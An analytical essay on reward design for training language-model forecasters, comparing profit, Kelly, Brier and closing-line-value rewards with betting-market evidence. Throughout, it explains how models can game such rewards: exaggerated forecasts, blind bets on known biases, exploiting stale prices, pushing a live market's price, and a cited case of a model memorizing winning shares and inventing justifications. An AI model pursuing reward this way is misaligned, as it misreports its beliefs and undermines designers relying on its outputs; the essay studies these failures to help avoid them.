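A bookmaker charging a 10% commission makes a 5% profit if the money is evenly split between the two sides or if each side is equally likely to win. The profit rises to 6.1% if 63% of the money is on a side that wins 48% of the time. Levitt used the actual picks to estimate that bookmakers increased their gross profit by 23%. The picks were contest entries, not real bets, but they are consistent with results from 21 seasons, in which away favourites beat the spread only 46.7% of the time.

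This bias is the opposite of the one at the racetrack, because here the favourites are too expensive. Its size is limited, because if it were larger, unbiased bettors could profit by always taking the other side. Betting against every away favourite would have won 53.3% of the time, just above the 52.4% needed to break even. The difference is less than one standard error, so the small profit could easily be luck.

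Comparing several bookmakers' prices is not a reliable check on such distortions. Moskowitz notes that when one of three leading bookmakers changes its price, others follow even if they have taken no significant bets. Matching prices from many bookmakers may therefore contain little more information than a single price.

### Wash trading and prices that are cheap to move

Wash trading means trading mainly to make a market look active, without really changing who bears the risk. To limit its effect on their results, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe removed purchases by accounts that traded mostly with a few partners. For each buyer, they squared each partner's share of the buyer's trading, added the squares, and excluded the buyer if the total was 0.5 or more. An account that splits its trading equally between two partners has a total of exactly 0.5.

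The filter flagged 17.7% of accounts but only 3.9% of the money spent. The share of accounts is a weak measure of how many people cheat, because an account that made one honest trade scores 1 and fails the test. The filter can also miss someone who trades among many of their own accounts. Wash trades at the going price don't make the price wrong, but they make volume a poor guide to which prices to trust.

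Moving a price can be cheap if the designer records only the last trade. In the Kalshi inflation market, buying a single contract for 32 cents would have raised the last traded price from 28 to 32 cents. Buying everything on offer at 32 and 33 cents would have cost about $3,370. Many markets are small, with a median of $8,982 staked per contract in the data of Bürgi and colleagues. The midpoint between the best offers, or an average over several hours, is harder to move than the last trade. A model training on past prices can't manipulate them, so past manipulation adds error to its rewards but doesn't give it a new way to exploit them.

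### What a blind rule would earn

A profit reward can train a model to follow a blind rule, which means betting on every case of a known bias without looking at the individual event. The table gives approximate returns. The Kalshi fees are those charged until April 2025, and makers paid no fees during that period.

| Bias | Size | Blind rule | Before costs | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite–longshot, US racetracks | Horses at 100/1 or longer lose 61% | Back the favourite in every race | 17.5 points better than random bets | −5.5% |
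| Favourite–longshot, Kalshi | Contracts up to 10 cents lose over 60% | Offer to buy contracts at 50 cents or more | +2.6% | +2.6% |
| Overpriced Yes, Kalshi | Yes at 1 cent loses 41% | Buy No at 99 cents | +0.4% | +0.3% |
| Favourite–longshot, Polymarket | Contracts below 10 cents lose 19% per dollar | Buy every contract at 90 cents or more | +0.8% | Positive only if costs are below 0.8% |
| Overreaction to recent form, basketball | About half of all price moves reverse | At the close, bet against teams in good form | +0.5% a year | Negative, with a commission of about 10% |
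| Overpriced away favourites, NFL | They beat the spread 46.7% of the time | Bet against every away favourite | +6.6% | +1.8% |

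## Rewarding profit against the market price

A profit reward turns the model's forecast into a simulated bet at the market price and uses the bet's profit or loss as the reward. The best policy depends on how the designer sizes the bet. Three common ways of sizing it all produce a reward called "profit", but only one makes reporting honest probabilities the best policy.

### Three bets on the same forecast

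Under the simplest betting rule, the model always buys one contract. If p is above m, it buys a Yes contract and earns y − m. If p is below m, it buys a No contract for 1 − m and earns m − y. The expected profit is q − m for Yes and m − q for No, so the forecast affects expected profit only through which side of the price it falls on. This is binary accuracy with the threshold moved from one half to the market price. At a price of 0.50 and a true chance of 0.60, forecasts of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.99 all earn 0.10 on average.

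An obvious repair is to bet more when the model disagrees more with the price. Suppose the model buys 2(p − m) contracts, with a negative number meaning No contracts. Its profit is

2(p − m)(y − m) = [(m − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − m)².

The bracketed part is the improvement in Brier score over the market. The last term is a bonus for disagreeing with the price, which the model receives regardless of the outcome. The expected profit is 2(p − m)(q − m), which keeps rising with p whenever q is above m. In the same example, an honest forecast of 0.60 earns 0.02 on average and a forecast of 1 earns 0.10. The forecast of 1 has an expected Brier score 0.15 worse than the market's, but the bonus of 0.25 is larger than that loss.

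The bonus exists because the simulation lets the model buy any number of contracts at the same price. If the price instead rose steadily from m to p as the model bought, the average price paid would be (m + p)/2, and the profit would exactly equal the improvement in Brier score. Some early prediction markets worked this way, using an automated market maker, a program that raised its price after each purchase.

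Kelly betting, which John Kelly published in 1956, sets the stake as a share of the bettor's money (the bankroll). When p is above m, the share is (p − m)/(1 − m). If the event happens, the bankroll grows by a factor of p/m, and if it doesn't, it changes by a factor of (1 − p)/(1 − m). The same two factors apply to bets on No. Taking the logarithm gives

change in log wealth = y · ln(p/m) + (1 − y) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)),

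which is the model's log score minus the market's. The market's part doesn't depend on p, so this reward is strictly proper. *KellyBench* (2026), a sports-betting environment for language models, uses the change in log wealth after each day of matches as its reward.

The table gives the expected reward for several reports when the price is 0.50 and the true chance is 0.60.

| Reported forecast | One contract | 2(p − m) contracts | Kelly, log wealth | Brier improvement over the market |
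|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.010 | −0.025 | −0.013 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.040 | −0.002 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 | −∞ | −0.150 |

The logarithm is essential because if the designer uses Kelly stakes but rewards the profit in money, the expected reward is (p − m)(q − m)/(m(1 − m)). This is again linear in p, so the best report is again 0 or 1.

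### When a comparison with the market changes training

Under GRPO, the Kelly reward trains the same model as the plain log score. The Kelly reward is the log score minus the market's log score, and all the attempts at a question share one price and one outcome, so they share one market score. Subtracting that score shifts every reward in the group by the same amount. GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group's mean, and the shift doesn't change the standard deviation. The same holds for a Brier score measured relative to the market.

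Subtracting the market's score from the model's matters when the training algorithm compares rewards across questions. Suppose an event priced at 0.90 fails to happen. A model that forecast 0.88 gets a Brier reward of −0.77, far below the average for most question sets, although its forecast was better than the market's. Subtracting the market's score of −0.81 gives a reward of +0.04. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained its best system with an algorithm called ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline instead of a group mean. With such a baseline, subtracting the market's score could remove some of the outcome noise.

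Measuring reward against the market price also matters when an agent chooses which questions to forecast. A plain Brier reward favours easy questions, since an honest forecast loses 0.02 on average when an event has a 98% chance and 0.25 when it has a 50% chance. Measured against a correct market price, an honest forecast earns zero on both questions.

Reducing the comparison with the market to a win or a loss can make a dishonest forecast earn more than an honest one. Suppose the model earns 1 whenever its score beats the market's, the price is 0.80, and the true chance is 0.70. Any forecast above 0.80 beats the market if the event happens, which is 70% of the time, while the honest forecast of 0.70 wins only 30% of the time. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by forecasting just above the price, even though the true chance is below it.

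GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect on money profits. If a Yes contract costs 0.10 and the event has a true chance q of 0.20, buying Yes earns 0.10 on average. The gain of 0.90 in one case out of five outweighs the loss of 0.10 in the other four. After division, a group's gains and losses are the same size whichever way the event goes. Training then pushes towards No in four cases out of five, so the average push towards Yes is 2q − 1, or −0.6. The price no longer matters, and the profit reward reduces to binary accuracy, whether each bet is for one contract or 2(p − m) contracts.

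### Accurate forecasters who lose and inaccurate ones who win

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, extend the Brier identity to every strictly proper score. Each such score has a matching rule for sizing bets, and the expected profit under that rule is

improvement in score over the market + divergence − cost of moving the price.

The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price and is never negative. For the Brier score, it is (p − m)² and the rule is to buy 2(p − m) contracts. A forecaster who beats the market on a proper score therefore expects a profit from the matching bets, as long as the market is deep enough for the divergence to cover the cost of moving the price. Gu and colleagues also prove that no essentially different sizing rule has this guarantee. This second result matters little on yes/no questions, because any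 bet on the right side of the price is profitable. With three or more outcomes, whether the bets make money overall depends on their sizes.

In one of the paper's examples, a market gives three outcomes probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, but their true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster gives 64%, 32% and 4%, which is slightly closer to the truth than the market by the Brier score. Kelly betting on this forecast loses 28% of the stake on average, while betting by the Brier rule makes a profit. Kelly betting loses because it follows the log score, on which the forecaster does much worse than the market.

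The reverse can happen with only two outcomes. If the price is 0.50 and the true chance is 0.60, a forecast of 0.90 is three times as far from the truth as the price is. Buying Yes on that forecast still earns 0.10 per contract on average, because the forecast and the true chance are both above the price.

*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) builds a strategy on this. A bookmaker has to offer a price on everything, while a bettor only has to find the direction of the bookmaker's errors. The bettor's own errors do little harm if they are unrelated to the bookmaker's. For example, suppose the true chance is always 50% and the bookmaker's price is 45% or 55%, equally often. The bettor's model forecasts 40%, 50% or 60%, equally often and independently of the bookmaker. The model's average squared error is 0.0067, against the bookmaker's 0.0025. But the bettor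 always picks the right side when the forecast is 50%, and picks it half the time when the forecast is 40% or 60%, so the bettor earns an average of 0.017 per contract before the bookmaker's margin. If the model instead forecast 40% whenever the bookmaker's price was 45%, and 60% whenever it was 55%, the bettor would lose an average of 0.05 per contract.

Hubáček and Šír therefore propose training the model to make its errors less correlated with the market's, even though this makes its forecasts somewhat less accurate. That is sensible for a bettor, although most of their theory leaves out the bookmaker's margin. It is the wrong objective for someone who wants to know the probability of an event.

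### What happened when models' forecasts became bets

Gu and colleagues tested their sizing rules on 94,453 archived forecasts that 18 models made on Kalshi and Polymarket questions. Some of the 18 were the same model with different prompts. They simulated bets at the recorded buying and selling prices and assumed that the bets never moved those prices. Five of the 18 had better Brier scores than the market, and all five made a statistically significant profit under the Brier rule. Of the 13 that scored worse, five also made a profit, but only one of those profits was significant.

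The table splits five models' returns into the two parts of the Brier identity, as percentages of the money staked. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how far one should have moved from the price towards the model's forecast to get the best Brier score.

| Model | Improvement over the market | Bonus for disagreement | Return | Best move towards the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
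| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5+ (prompt B) | −58.4 | +64.0 | +5.6 | 4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 | −7% |

If a model's disagreements with the market were the right size, the first two columns would be equal on average. The bonus is larger in every row, so all five models disagreed too strongly. Gemini had the highest return of the 18, but Claude Fable 5's disagreements were closer to the right size. GPT-5.5 evidently had some information that the price didn't reflect, since moving a quarter of the way from the price to its forecasts would have beaten the market. Its own forecasts were worse than the price, and a profit reward would have given it no incentive to move them closer to the price.

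In the same test, Kelly betting lost essentially the whole bankroll for 17 of the 18 models and multiplied it about thirteenfold for the other. Gu and colleagues blame miscalibrated forecasts, and Kelly stakes are very sensitive to overconfidence. The stake formula in their appendix may also have contributed. It divides by one minus the market price for bets on either side, so a forecast of 0.60 against a price of 0.90 would give a stake of three times the bankroll on No. The correct Kelly stake is one third of the bankroll.

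In a later live pilot, in April and May 2026, Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days, starting with $200 and ending with $360.67. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. One market, on the size of the US oil reserve, produced $45.65 of the $160.67 profit. The trade relied on the timing of the official report, which measured the reserve at 7 a.m. on a Friday, before an announced release of oil could show up in the figures. The agent bought Yes contracts at 12 cents and sold them the next day at 87. The pilot is too small to show a lasting advantage, it excluded one market with unclear rules, and Kagan works for Kalshi. But it shows that the strategy can work with real fees and offers, though only 236 of the agent's 396 orders were matched with a buyer or seller.

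The trading simulation in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used the simplest of the three bets. It bought one contract for each test question, on the model's side of the last quoted Polymarket price, and added one cent for costs. The best trained system made $52 on bets costing $433, even though its forecasts were less accurate than the market's. OpenAI's o1 made $39. Almost all of the trained system's profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Its bets did no better than chance on questions where the market was confident.

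Those results fit Hubáček and Šír's argument that a less accurate forecaster can make money. But the untrained model also made a profit, with even less accurate forecasts, which suggests that some of the money was easy to make. The last quoted price may have been out of date in quiet markets, since the test excluded only questions with no trading. A comparison with a rule that ignores the question, such as always buying No, would have helped to separate profit due to the model's knowledge from profit due to errors in the prices.

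Models have done worse in real trading. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and each lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same models also traded on Polymarket for the last four weeks of that period and lost an average of only 1.1%. The best result there was 0%, from a model that never placed a trade. The model that was right most often on Polymarket, on 71.4% of its settled bets, lost 1.85%, while one that was right on 10.5% lost 0.09%.

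Luck plays a large part in results like these. If a contract costs 50 cents and its true chance is 52%, it takes about 2,500 bets for the average profit to reach twice its standard error. The problem is worse at long odds. *JockeyBench* (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash bet on the same set of horse races in six separate runs. Five runs lost an average of 47,568 yen, and one gained 1,470 yen because of a few wins at odds of 10 or more. A profit reward would have reinforced the winning run, even though its chosen horses won only about half as often as the model predicted and four of the losing runs had better Brier scores.

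### What models learned when profit was the reward

Few teams have trained language models directly on profit, and most of their experiments concern share trading or simulated markets, not yes/no questions. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small models with GRPO in a simulated market where each trader privately learns an asset's value and decides how much to order. Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself, learned to order exactly the number given as the value in its prompt. It placed the same orders when it had no rivals and when a rival traded more aggressively. In one version of the market, this fixed rule earned about 1.15 times the profit of ordinary competition, as much as traders could have made by colluding, so the profit alone could have been mistaken for evidence of strategy.

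In *Trade-R1* (Sun and colleagues, 2026), a model picks Chinese shares after reading a summary of the day's news, and its reward is the shares' return over the next ten days relative to the market index. Sun and colleagues report that rewarding returns alone leads a model to memorize which shares did well in the training period and invent reasons for choosing them. This is also a blind rule, since the model can follow it without using the news. To prevent this, they have another language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the evidence, the reasoning and the choice fit together. The reward then multiplies gains by 0.5 + s and losses by 2 − s, where s is the rating.

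The remedy reduces the problem in their tests, but it creates another shortcut. When s is 1, the reward multiplies gains by 1.5 and leaves losses unchanged. A share that is equally likely to rise or fall by 10% then has an expected reward of +2.5%, and one that is equally likely to rise or fall by 20% has +5%. The model can therefore increase its expected reward by arguing well for riskier shares.

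Other teams use rewards other than raw profit. *Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adjusts past price changes for how much each share normally moves, sorts them into five ratings from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and rewards the model for choosing the right one. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) uses a Kelly-style reward based on log returns in trading environments. It bounds the reward because the penalty would otherwise grow without limit as the bankroll approaches zero. Bounding the reward can cause the same problem as capping the log score.

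### Ways to earn profit without a better forecast

The blind rules in the previous section all earn more than they should under a profit reward. For example, Kalshi contracts that cost 5 cents pay out about 3.4% of the time. With bets of 2(p − m) contracts, reporting the true 3.4% earns 0.0005 on average, while reporting 0 earns 0.0016, about three times as much. The model can do this on every cheap contract without reading the question. A proper score also rewards the model for learning that cheap contracts are overpriced, but only until it reports 3.4%, which is the right answer if it knows nothing else.

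A simulation can also credit a model with unearned profit by using stale or untradable quotes. In the Kalshi inflation market described earlier, the last trade was at 28 cents, but a Yes contract cost 32. If the true chance were 31%, a simulation using the last trade would credit the model with an average gain of 3 cents per contract, while a real buyer would lose 1 cent on average. The profit can also be unearned if the simulation lets the model read an article published at noon and then bet at the 9 a.m. price.

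An archived forecast in Gu and colleagues' data shows how large the distortion can be. Market prices implied a 98% chance of more than two inches of rain in Dallas in January 2026 and an even higher chance of more than three inches. At least one of these prices was wrong, since any month with more than three inches also has more than two. Gemini 3's forecast for more than two inches was 22%, and the simulation credited it with a 1,900% return on No contracts bought at 5 cents. The forecast was right and the reasoning was good, but the mispricing may have occurred because few people were trading, and a real bettor might have found very few contracts for sale at 5 cents. In a training set, a few such prices could outweigh hundreds of ordinary questions.

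If the model chooses its own stake and the reward is money, it should bet as much as it can whenever it sees an advantage. Someone who stakes everything on a 60% chance at even odds, ten times in a row, multiplies their money by 6.2 on average but goes broke 99.4% of the time. *Prediction Arena* limited each model to 15% of its account in any one market. A limit like this prevents ruin in a single bet, but the best policy is then to bet the limit whenever the model sees an advantage, so the size of the stake doesn't indicate the model's confidence. Using log wealth as the reward instead removes the incentive to overbet.

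Fees can have the opposite effect and train the model to stop betting. With Yes at 32 cents and No at 72, no bet is worthwhile for a forecast between 28% and 32%, so every forecast in that range earns zero. Early in training, when the model's forecasts are worse than the price, most of its bets lose money. Attempts that place no bet then have above-average rewards, and GRPO reinforces them. Once every attempt at a question ends without a bet, the model stops learning from that question, as happens when a model always answers "no". Declining to bet may be the right decision for a trader, as the Polymarket results suggest, but it doesn't help train a forecaster. A designer who wants forecasts can require a probability on every question and leave fees out of the reward.

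### The case for profit

The best argument for a profit reward is that it rewards only information that the market lacks. A model that copies the market price gets a good Brier score but no profit. Profit also gives more weight to small advantages than the Brier score does. If a model knows the true chance and buys one contract at a price of 50%, its expected profit is 0.02 when the true chance is 52% and 0.20 when it is 70%, which is ten times as much. Under the Brier score, the larger advantage improves the expected score a hundred times as much as the smaller one, so questions on which the model can improve only slightly on the price have almost no influence on training.

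The same feature makes profit a poor reward for learning what market prices already reflect. If a price is exactly right, one-contract bets and bets of 2(p − m) contracts earn nothing on average, whatever the model reports. A forecast of 10% for an event with a 90% chance loses nothing on average when the price is also 90%. A model trained this way would learn where prices tend to be wrong, and might be useless on a question that has no market. A Kelly reward avoids this problem, because any departure from a correct price lowers expected log wealth, but within GRPO it is equivalent to the log score.

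Profit is more convincing as a measurement than as a reward. Suppose again that prices are 50% and the model correctly forecasts 52%. On average, its bets of 2(p − m) contracts earn twice its improvement in Brier score, and the two quantities vary by almost the same amount. By the two-standard-error test, it takes about 2,500 questions to distinguish the profit from luck and about 10,000 to distinguish the Brier improvement from luck. A designer can therefore train on a proper score, then check whether the model has learned anything the market had missed by simulating its profit at prices that were actually available.

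## Rewarding a forecast for beating the closing price

Sports bettors often judge a bet by whether its price was better than the closing price, because it can take thousands of bets to tell skill from luck by profit alone. This comparison can be made into a reward in two ways. A win-or-lose reward gives the model 1 if its forecast scores better than the closing price and 0 if it doesn't. Closing line value ignores the outcome and rewards the model by how far the price moved in the direction of its bet. The win-or-lose reward encourages overconfident forecasts even when the closing price is perfect. Closing line value has far less outcome noise than profit, but its reliability depends on how accurate the closing price is.

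### Scoring better than the close

Suppose the designer compares the forecast p with the closing price c using the Brier or log score. The higher number scores better if the event happens, and the lower one scores better if it doesn't. If the event has probability q, a forecast above c therefore wins with probability q, and a forecast below c wins with probability 1 − q. The model should report more than c whenever q is above one half and less than c whenever q is below one half, regardless of whether q is above or below c.

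A less accurate forecast can therefore win more often, as it can in a win-or-lose comparison against the current market price. If the price closes at 0.90 and the true chance is 0.80, an honest forecast of 0.80 wins 20% of the time and a forecast of 0.91 wins 80% of the time. But the forecast of 0.91 has the highest expected Brier loss, at 0.172, compared with 0.170 for the closing price and 0.160 for the honest forecast.

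The model must answer before the market closes, so it can't aim just above c. Suppose it knows only that closing prices are calibrated, even among questions that look alike to it. Raising the forecast past a possible closing price c turns a loss into a win if the event happens, which has probability c, and a win into a loss if it doesn't, which has probability 1 − c. The net change in the chance of winning is 2c − 1, which is positive when c is above one half and negative when it is below. The chance of winning is therefore highest for a forecast of 0 or 1. For a likely event, binary accuracy gives forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same score, but this reward favours 0.99.

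If the prompt includes a recent price, a model can exploit this reward by adjusting that price slightly, without knowing anything about the event. Suppose calibrated prices stand at 0.85 and hardly move before the close. A model that always says 0.86 beats the close 85% of the time, although its average Brier loss is 0.0001 higher than the market's. If such prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving each one 0.01 further from 0.5 wins about 75% of the time.

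The same problem affects forecasting contests between people. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, so well-calibrated people can look overconfident. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, illustrate this with the same numbers as above, where one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and the other believes it has a 90% chance. They also describe how Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

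Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if it picks the winner without any randomness. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results and an infinite number of possible forecasts, so some dishonest forecasts must do as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on the difference between their own proper score and the average of the others' scores. With two forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, the chance is

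1/2 + (own score − rival's score)/2.

In the example, if the score is 1 minus the Brier loss, an honest forecast of 0.80 wins 50.5% of the time and a forecast of 0.91 wins 49.9%. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores would break the incentive to be honest, because the sum depends on the outcome. GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes trouble for the same reason.

A designer training a model doesn't have to award a single prize, so the reward can simply be the difference between the forecast's score and the closing price's score. But under GRPO, this reward trains the same model as the plain Brier or log score, as do scores measured relative to the market price.

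### Rewarding the price move

Closing line value is c − m for a Yes contract and m − c for a No contract. To see how it relates to profit, split the profit on a Yes contract at the close:

y − m = (c − m) + (y − c).

The first bracket is closing line value. If the closing price is unbiased, the second bracket averages zero whatever information was available when the model bet, so dropping it removes most of the noise without changing the expected reward.

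The difference in noise is large. At a price near 0.50, the profit on one contract has a standard deviation of about 0.50, which is why a two-cent advantage took about 2,500 bets to detect in the earlier calculation. If price moves before the close have a standard deviation of five cents, the same advantage in closing line value takes

(2 × 0.05 / 0.02)² = 25 questions.

Only about 1% of the variance in profit comes from the price move, and the rest comes from what happens after the close. For a question that takes years to resolve, using the price a month after the forecast would also provide a reward much sooner.

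However, like profit in money, closing line value doesn't reward accurate probabilities. One-contract bets still reward only the choice of side, and bets of 2(p − m) contracts still favour a forecast of 0 or 1. The designer could score the forecast by its distance from the closing price c, but that would make c a substitute for the outcome.

Another problem is that GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes small and large price moves count equally. Prices on questions with a deadline often drift down while nothing happens and jump when news arrives. Suppose a contract costs 0.10 and has an 80% chance of closing at 0.08 and a 20% chance of closing at 0.18. The average closing price is 0.10, so neither side has an advantage. But after division, the model gets a push towards No four times out of five, and each push is as strong as the occasional one towards Yes. The model also learns nothing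 from questions whose price doesn't move, and in Moskowitz's data on US sports, most betting lines didn't move between the open and the close.

### What betting records show

Bettors usually measure closing line value in decimal odds. A bet at 2.10 has a closing line value of 5% if the closing price is 2.00 after the bookmaker's margin is removed. *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl* estimates the standard deviation of an even-money bet at about 1.0 in profit and 0.1 in closing line value, per unit staked. Buchdahl estimates that a bettor with a 5% advantage might need several thousand results to rule out luck, but perhaps as few as 50 closing prices.

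Buchdahl's system bets with other bookmakers when their odds are better than those of Pinnacle, a bookmaker known for accepting skilled customers. Over nearly 20,000 bets, it returned 3.4%, against the 4.0% that Pinnacle's odds implied. In a separate sample of 952 such bets, the odds at the bookmaker that took the bet shortened or stayed the same 756 times, and the average shortening was 3.94%. These results suggest that Pinnacle's odds are accurate and that slower bookmakers follow them. They don't show that a forecaster can predict Pinnacle's price moves. Buchdahl's article promotes a service that sells alerts about those moves.

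In *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, Whelan disputes the popular belief that beating the closing price guarantees a profit. Whelan collected odds from several US bookmakers for 3,670 NBA games, at six times from a day to ten minutes before the start, and calculated closing line value by comparing these odds with the median closing odds. Whelan then sorted the possible bets into ten equal groups by this value. Five groups had a positive average, but three of those lost money. The second-best group had an average closing line value of 5% and made a profit of 0.2%, while the best group made 11.4%.

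These results support the reward fairly well, although they show almost no profit for bettors. The average loss across all bets was about 4.5%, mostly because of the bookmakers' margin. Odds 5% better than average should therefore return about 1.05 × 0.955 − 1 = 0.3%, close to the actual 0.2%. A training simulation doesn't have to charge a margin, so it could credit the model with the whole 5%. But with 3,670 games, the uncertainty is roughly two percentage points, which is too large to rule out a partial reversal of the price moves. Some of the best bets may also have come from one bookmaker offering unusually generous odds rather than from a later move in the whole market.

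A closing price that was once reliable can also become less accurate. *A view from the Pinnacle* simulated bets in 22 European football leagues whenever another bookmaker's closing odds were better than Pinnacle's with the margin removed. From the 2019/20 season onwards, 23,418 bets returned 3.5%, against an expected 4.3%. From 2023/24 onwards, 6,806 bets returned 1.9%, against an expected 4.2%. The recent gap could be luck. It is less than two standard errors even if all the bets were at even odds, and football odds are often longer, which would make the standard error larger. Alternatively, arbitrage bettors, who exploit differences between bookmakers, may have pushed Pinnacle's closing odds in the wrong direction.

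### Earning reward from the market's mistakes

If the closing price is biased, the expected closing line value of a Yes contract is

(q − m) + (average closing price − q).

The first bracket is the model's real advantage, and the second is the bias in the closing price. The model therefore gets the same reward for predicting a one-cent bias as for finding a one-cent advantage.

Moskowitz found that about half of the price move before a game reverses, so a cent of closing line value was worth about half a cent of profit on average. This matters mainly because some moves reverse more than others. If every move reversed by half, the best side to bet on would stay the same. A model can learn only from predictable moves. It can't predict an injury that happens after its bet, but it can learn that bettors chase teams in good form, and the part of the move caused by that chasing reversed completely.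 A model could therefore earn reward by buying those teams early, without getting any better at predicting who will win.

Rewarding a model for beating the closing price can encourage losing bets when public enthusiasm moves the price. Suppose a popular team has a 0.48 chance of winning, but its supporters' bets reliably raise its price from 0.50 to 0.52. A model that buys at 0.50 is rewarded for the 0.02 gain in closing line value, even though the bet loses 0.02 on average. A reward based on profit would discourage this bet.

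The opposite problem arises when the model's forecast reflects information that never reaches the market price. If the true chance is 0.60 and the price stays at 0.50 until the close, a forecast of 0.60 earns no reward. Buchdahl acknowledges that skilled bettors with new forecasting methods may show no closing line value at first. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly objects that training only on market forecasts makes it hard for a model to surpass the market, and recommends using outcomes as well.

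In popular sports, this limit may not matter much yet. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared the closing odds for 104 football matches with forecasts that seven models made two hours before kick-off. The best model had a Brier score of 0.497, against 0.498 for the closing odds, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck.

Horse racing leaves more to learn before the close. In a version of *JockeyBench* that showed models the odds at the time of the forecast, their forecasts were barely better than those odds and remained 0.04 to 0.06 behind the closing market in average log score. A reward based on the closing price could teach a model to anticipate some of the market's late improvement, but part of that improvement probably came from information that didn't exist when the models made their forecasts.

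### Choosing a usable closing price

A closing price c is usable for this reward if the gap y − c between the outcome and the price averages zero in every group of questions the model could pick out when it bet, and if the model can't move c itself. A sports market has a natural close when the game begins, but even there the final price isn't always the most accurate. *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* followed prices at four bookmakers for 3,681 Major League Baseball games and found that, for weekend day games, prices at the start were significantly less accurate than those 90 minutes earlier.

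Many event markets have no natural close. They stay open while news arrives, and the price ends near 0 or 1. If the designer uses that final price as the closing price c, it almost equals the outcome y, so closing line value becomes ordinary profit with all its noise.

Using the last price before the event happens is worse, because the time at which the price is recorded depends on the outcome. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening before a deadline, with the same chance on each day that it hasn't yet happened. A correct price starts at 0.30 and falls towards 0 as the deadline approaches. If the designer records the price just before the event, or at the deadline if nothing happens, the average recorded price is only about 0.05. A model that always buys No at the start gets about 0.25 per contract in closing line value, even though every price was correct and its expected profit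 is zero.

A date fixed in advance avoids this, as long as the designer keeps the questions that resolve early. Halfway to the deadline, the correct price is about 0.16 if the event hasn't happened and 1 if it has. The probability-weighted average of the two is 0.30, so neither side has an advantage. If the designer drops the questions that have already resolved, only those priced at 0.16 remain, and always buying No earns about 0.14.

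A model that trades in a live market can affect the closing price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long such effects last in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. They randomly pushed each market's price up five points, pushed it down five points or left it alone. Each push cost at most 200 units of play money, worth $2 in charity donations. Only 25% of the effect disappeared after a week, and 41% after 60 days in markets that were still open.

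An agent could earn reward from such a push. If it buys contracts until the price rises from 0.50 to 0.55, it pays about 0.525 on average. If the price then moved as it typically did in this experiment, it would still be about 0.5375 a week later, so the agent would earn about 0.0125 per contract without any information. Markets were harder to move if they had more traders or if their question also appeared on Metaculus. An earlier experiment by Camerer found that the effect of large bets at racetracks vanished within about 20 minutes.

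Leaving time for other people to trade can reduce this incentive. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that pays each forecaster by how well their forecast matches the final one. If the final forecaster has enough independent information, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being dishonest while everyone else is honest. Without that information, an early forecaster can gain by exaggerating to make the final forecast more certain. The market therefore pays the last few forecasters a flat fee. Similarly, a designer could give no reward for bets made shortly before the close.

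This approach relies on other traders having a reason to care about the event. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that a market which resolves on its own final price is a bubble with no fundamental value. Something similar could happen if models trained on closing line value did most of the trading, because each would try to predict what the others would pay.

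A stale price at the time of the bet distorts this reward, as it does profit, because the model earns credit for a price move that had probably already happened. The designer should therefore use a price recorded after the latest evidence in the prompt.

Both prices must also be of the same type. In the Kalshi inflation market described earlier, the last trade was at 28 cents and the midpoint between the best offers was 30 cents. If m is the last trade and c is the midpoint, buying Yes earns two cents even if neither price changes. The same error occurs if the designer removes the bookmaker's margin from only one of the prices.

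### Training experiments that come closest

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on closing line value. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) lists the rewards used for forecasting agents: real outcomes, market outcomes, delayed labels and rubrics that grade the agent's work. Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcome and market rewards as a trade-off between variance and bias, which also applies to closing line value. The closest method is Levy's, which trains a model with market prices as the correct answers. The case for closing line value therefore rests on arithmetic and betting records, and nobody has shown that its lower noise improves forecasts after training.

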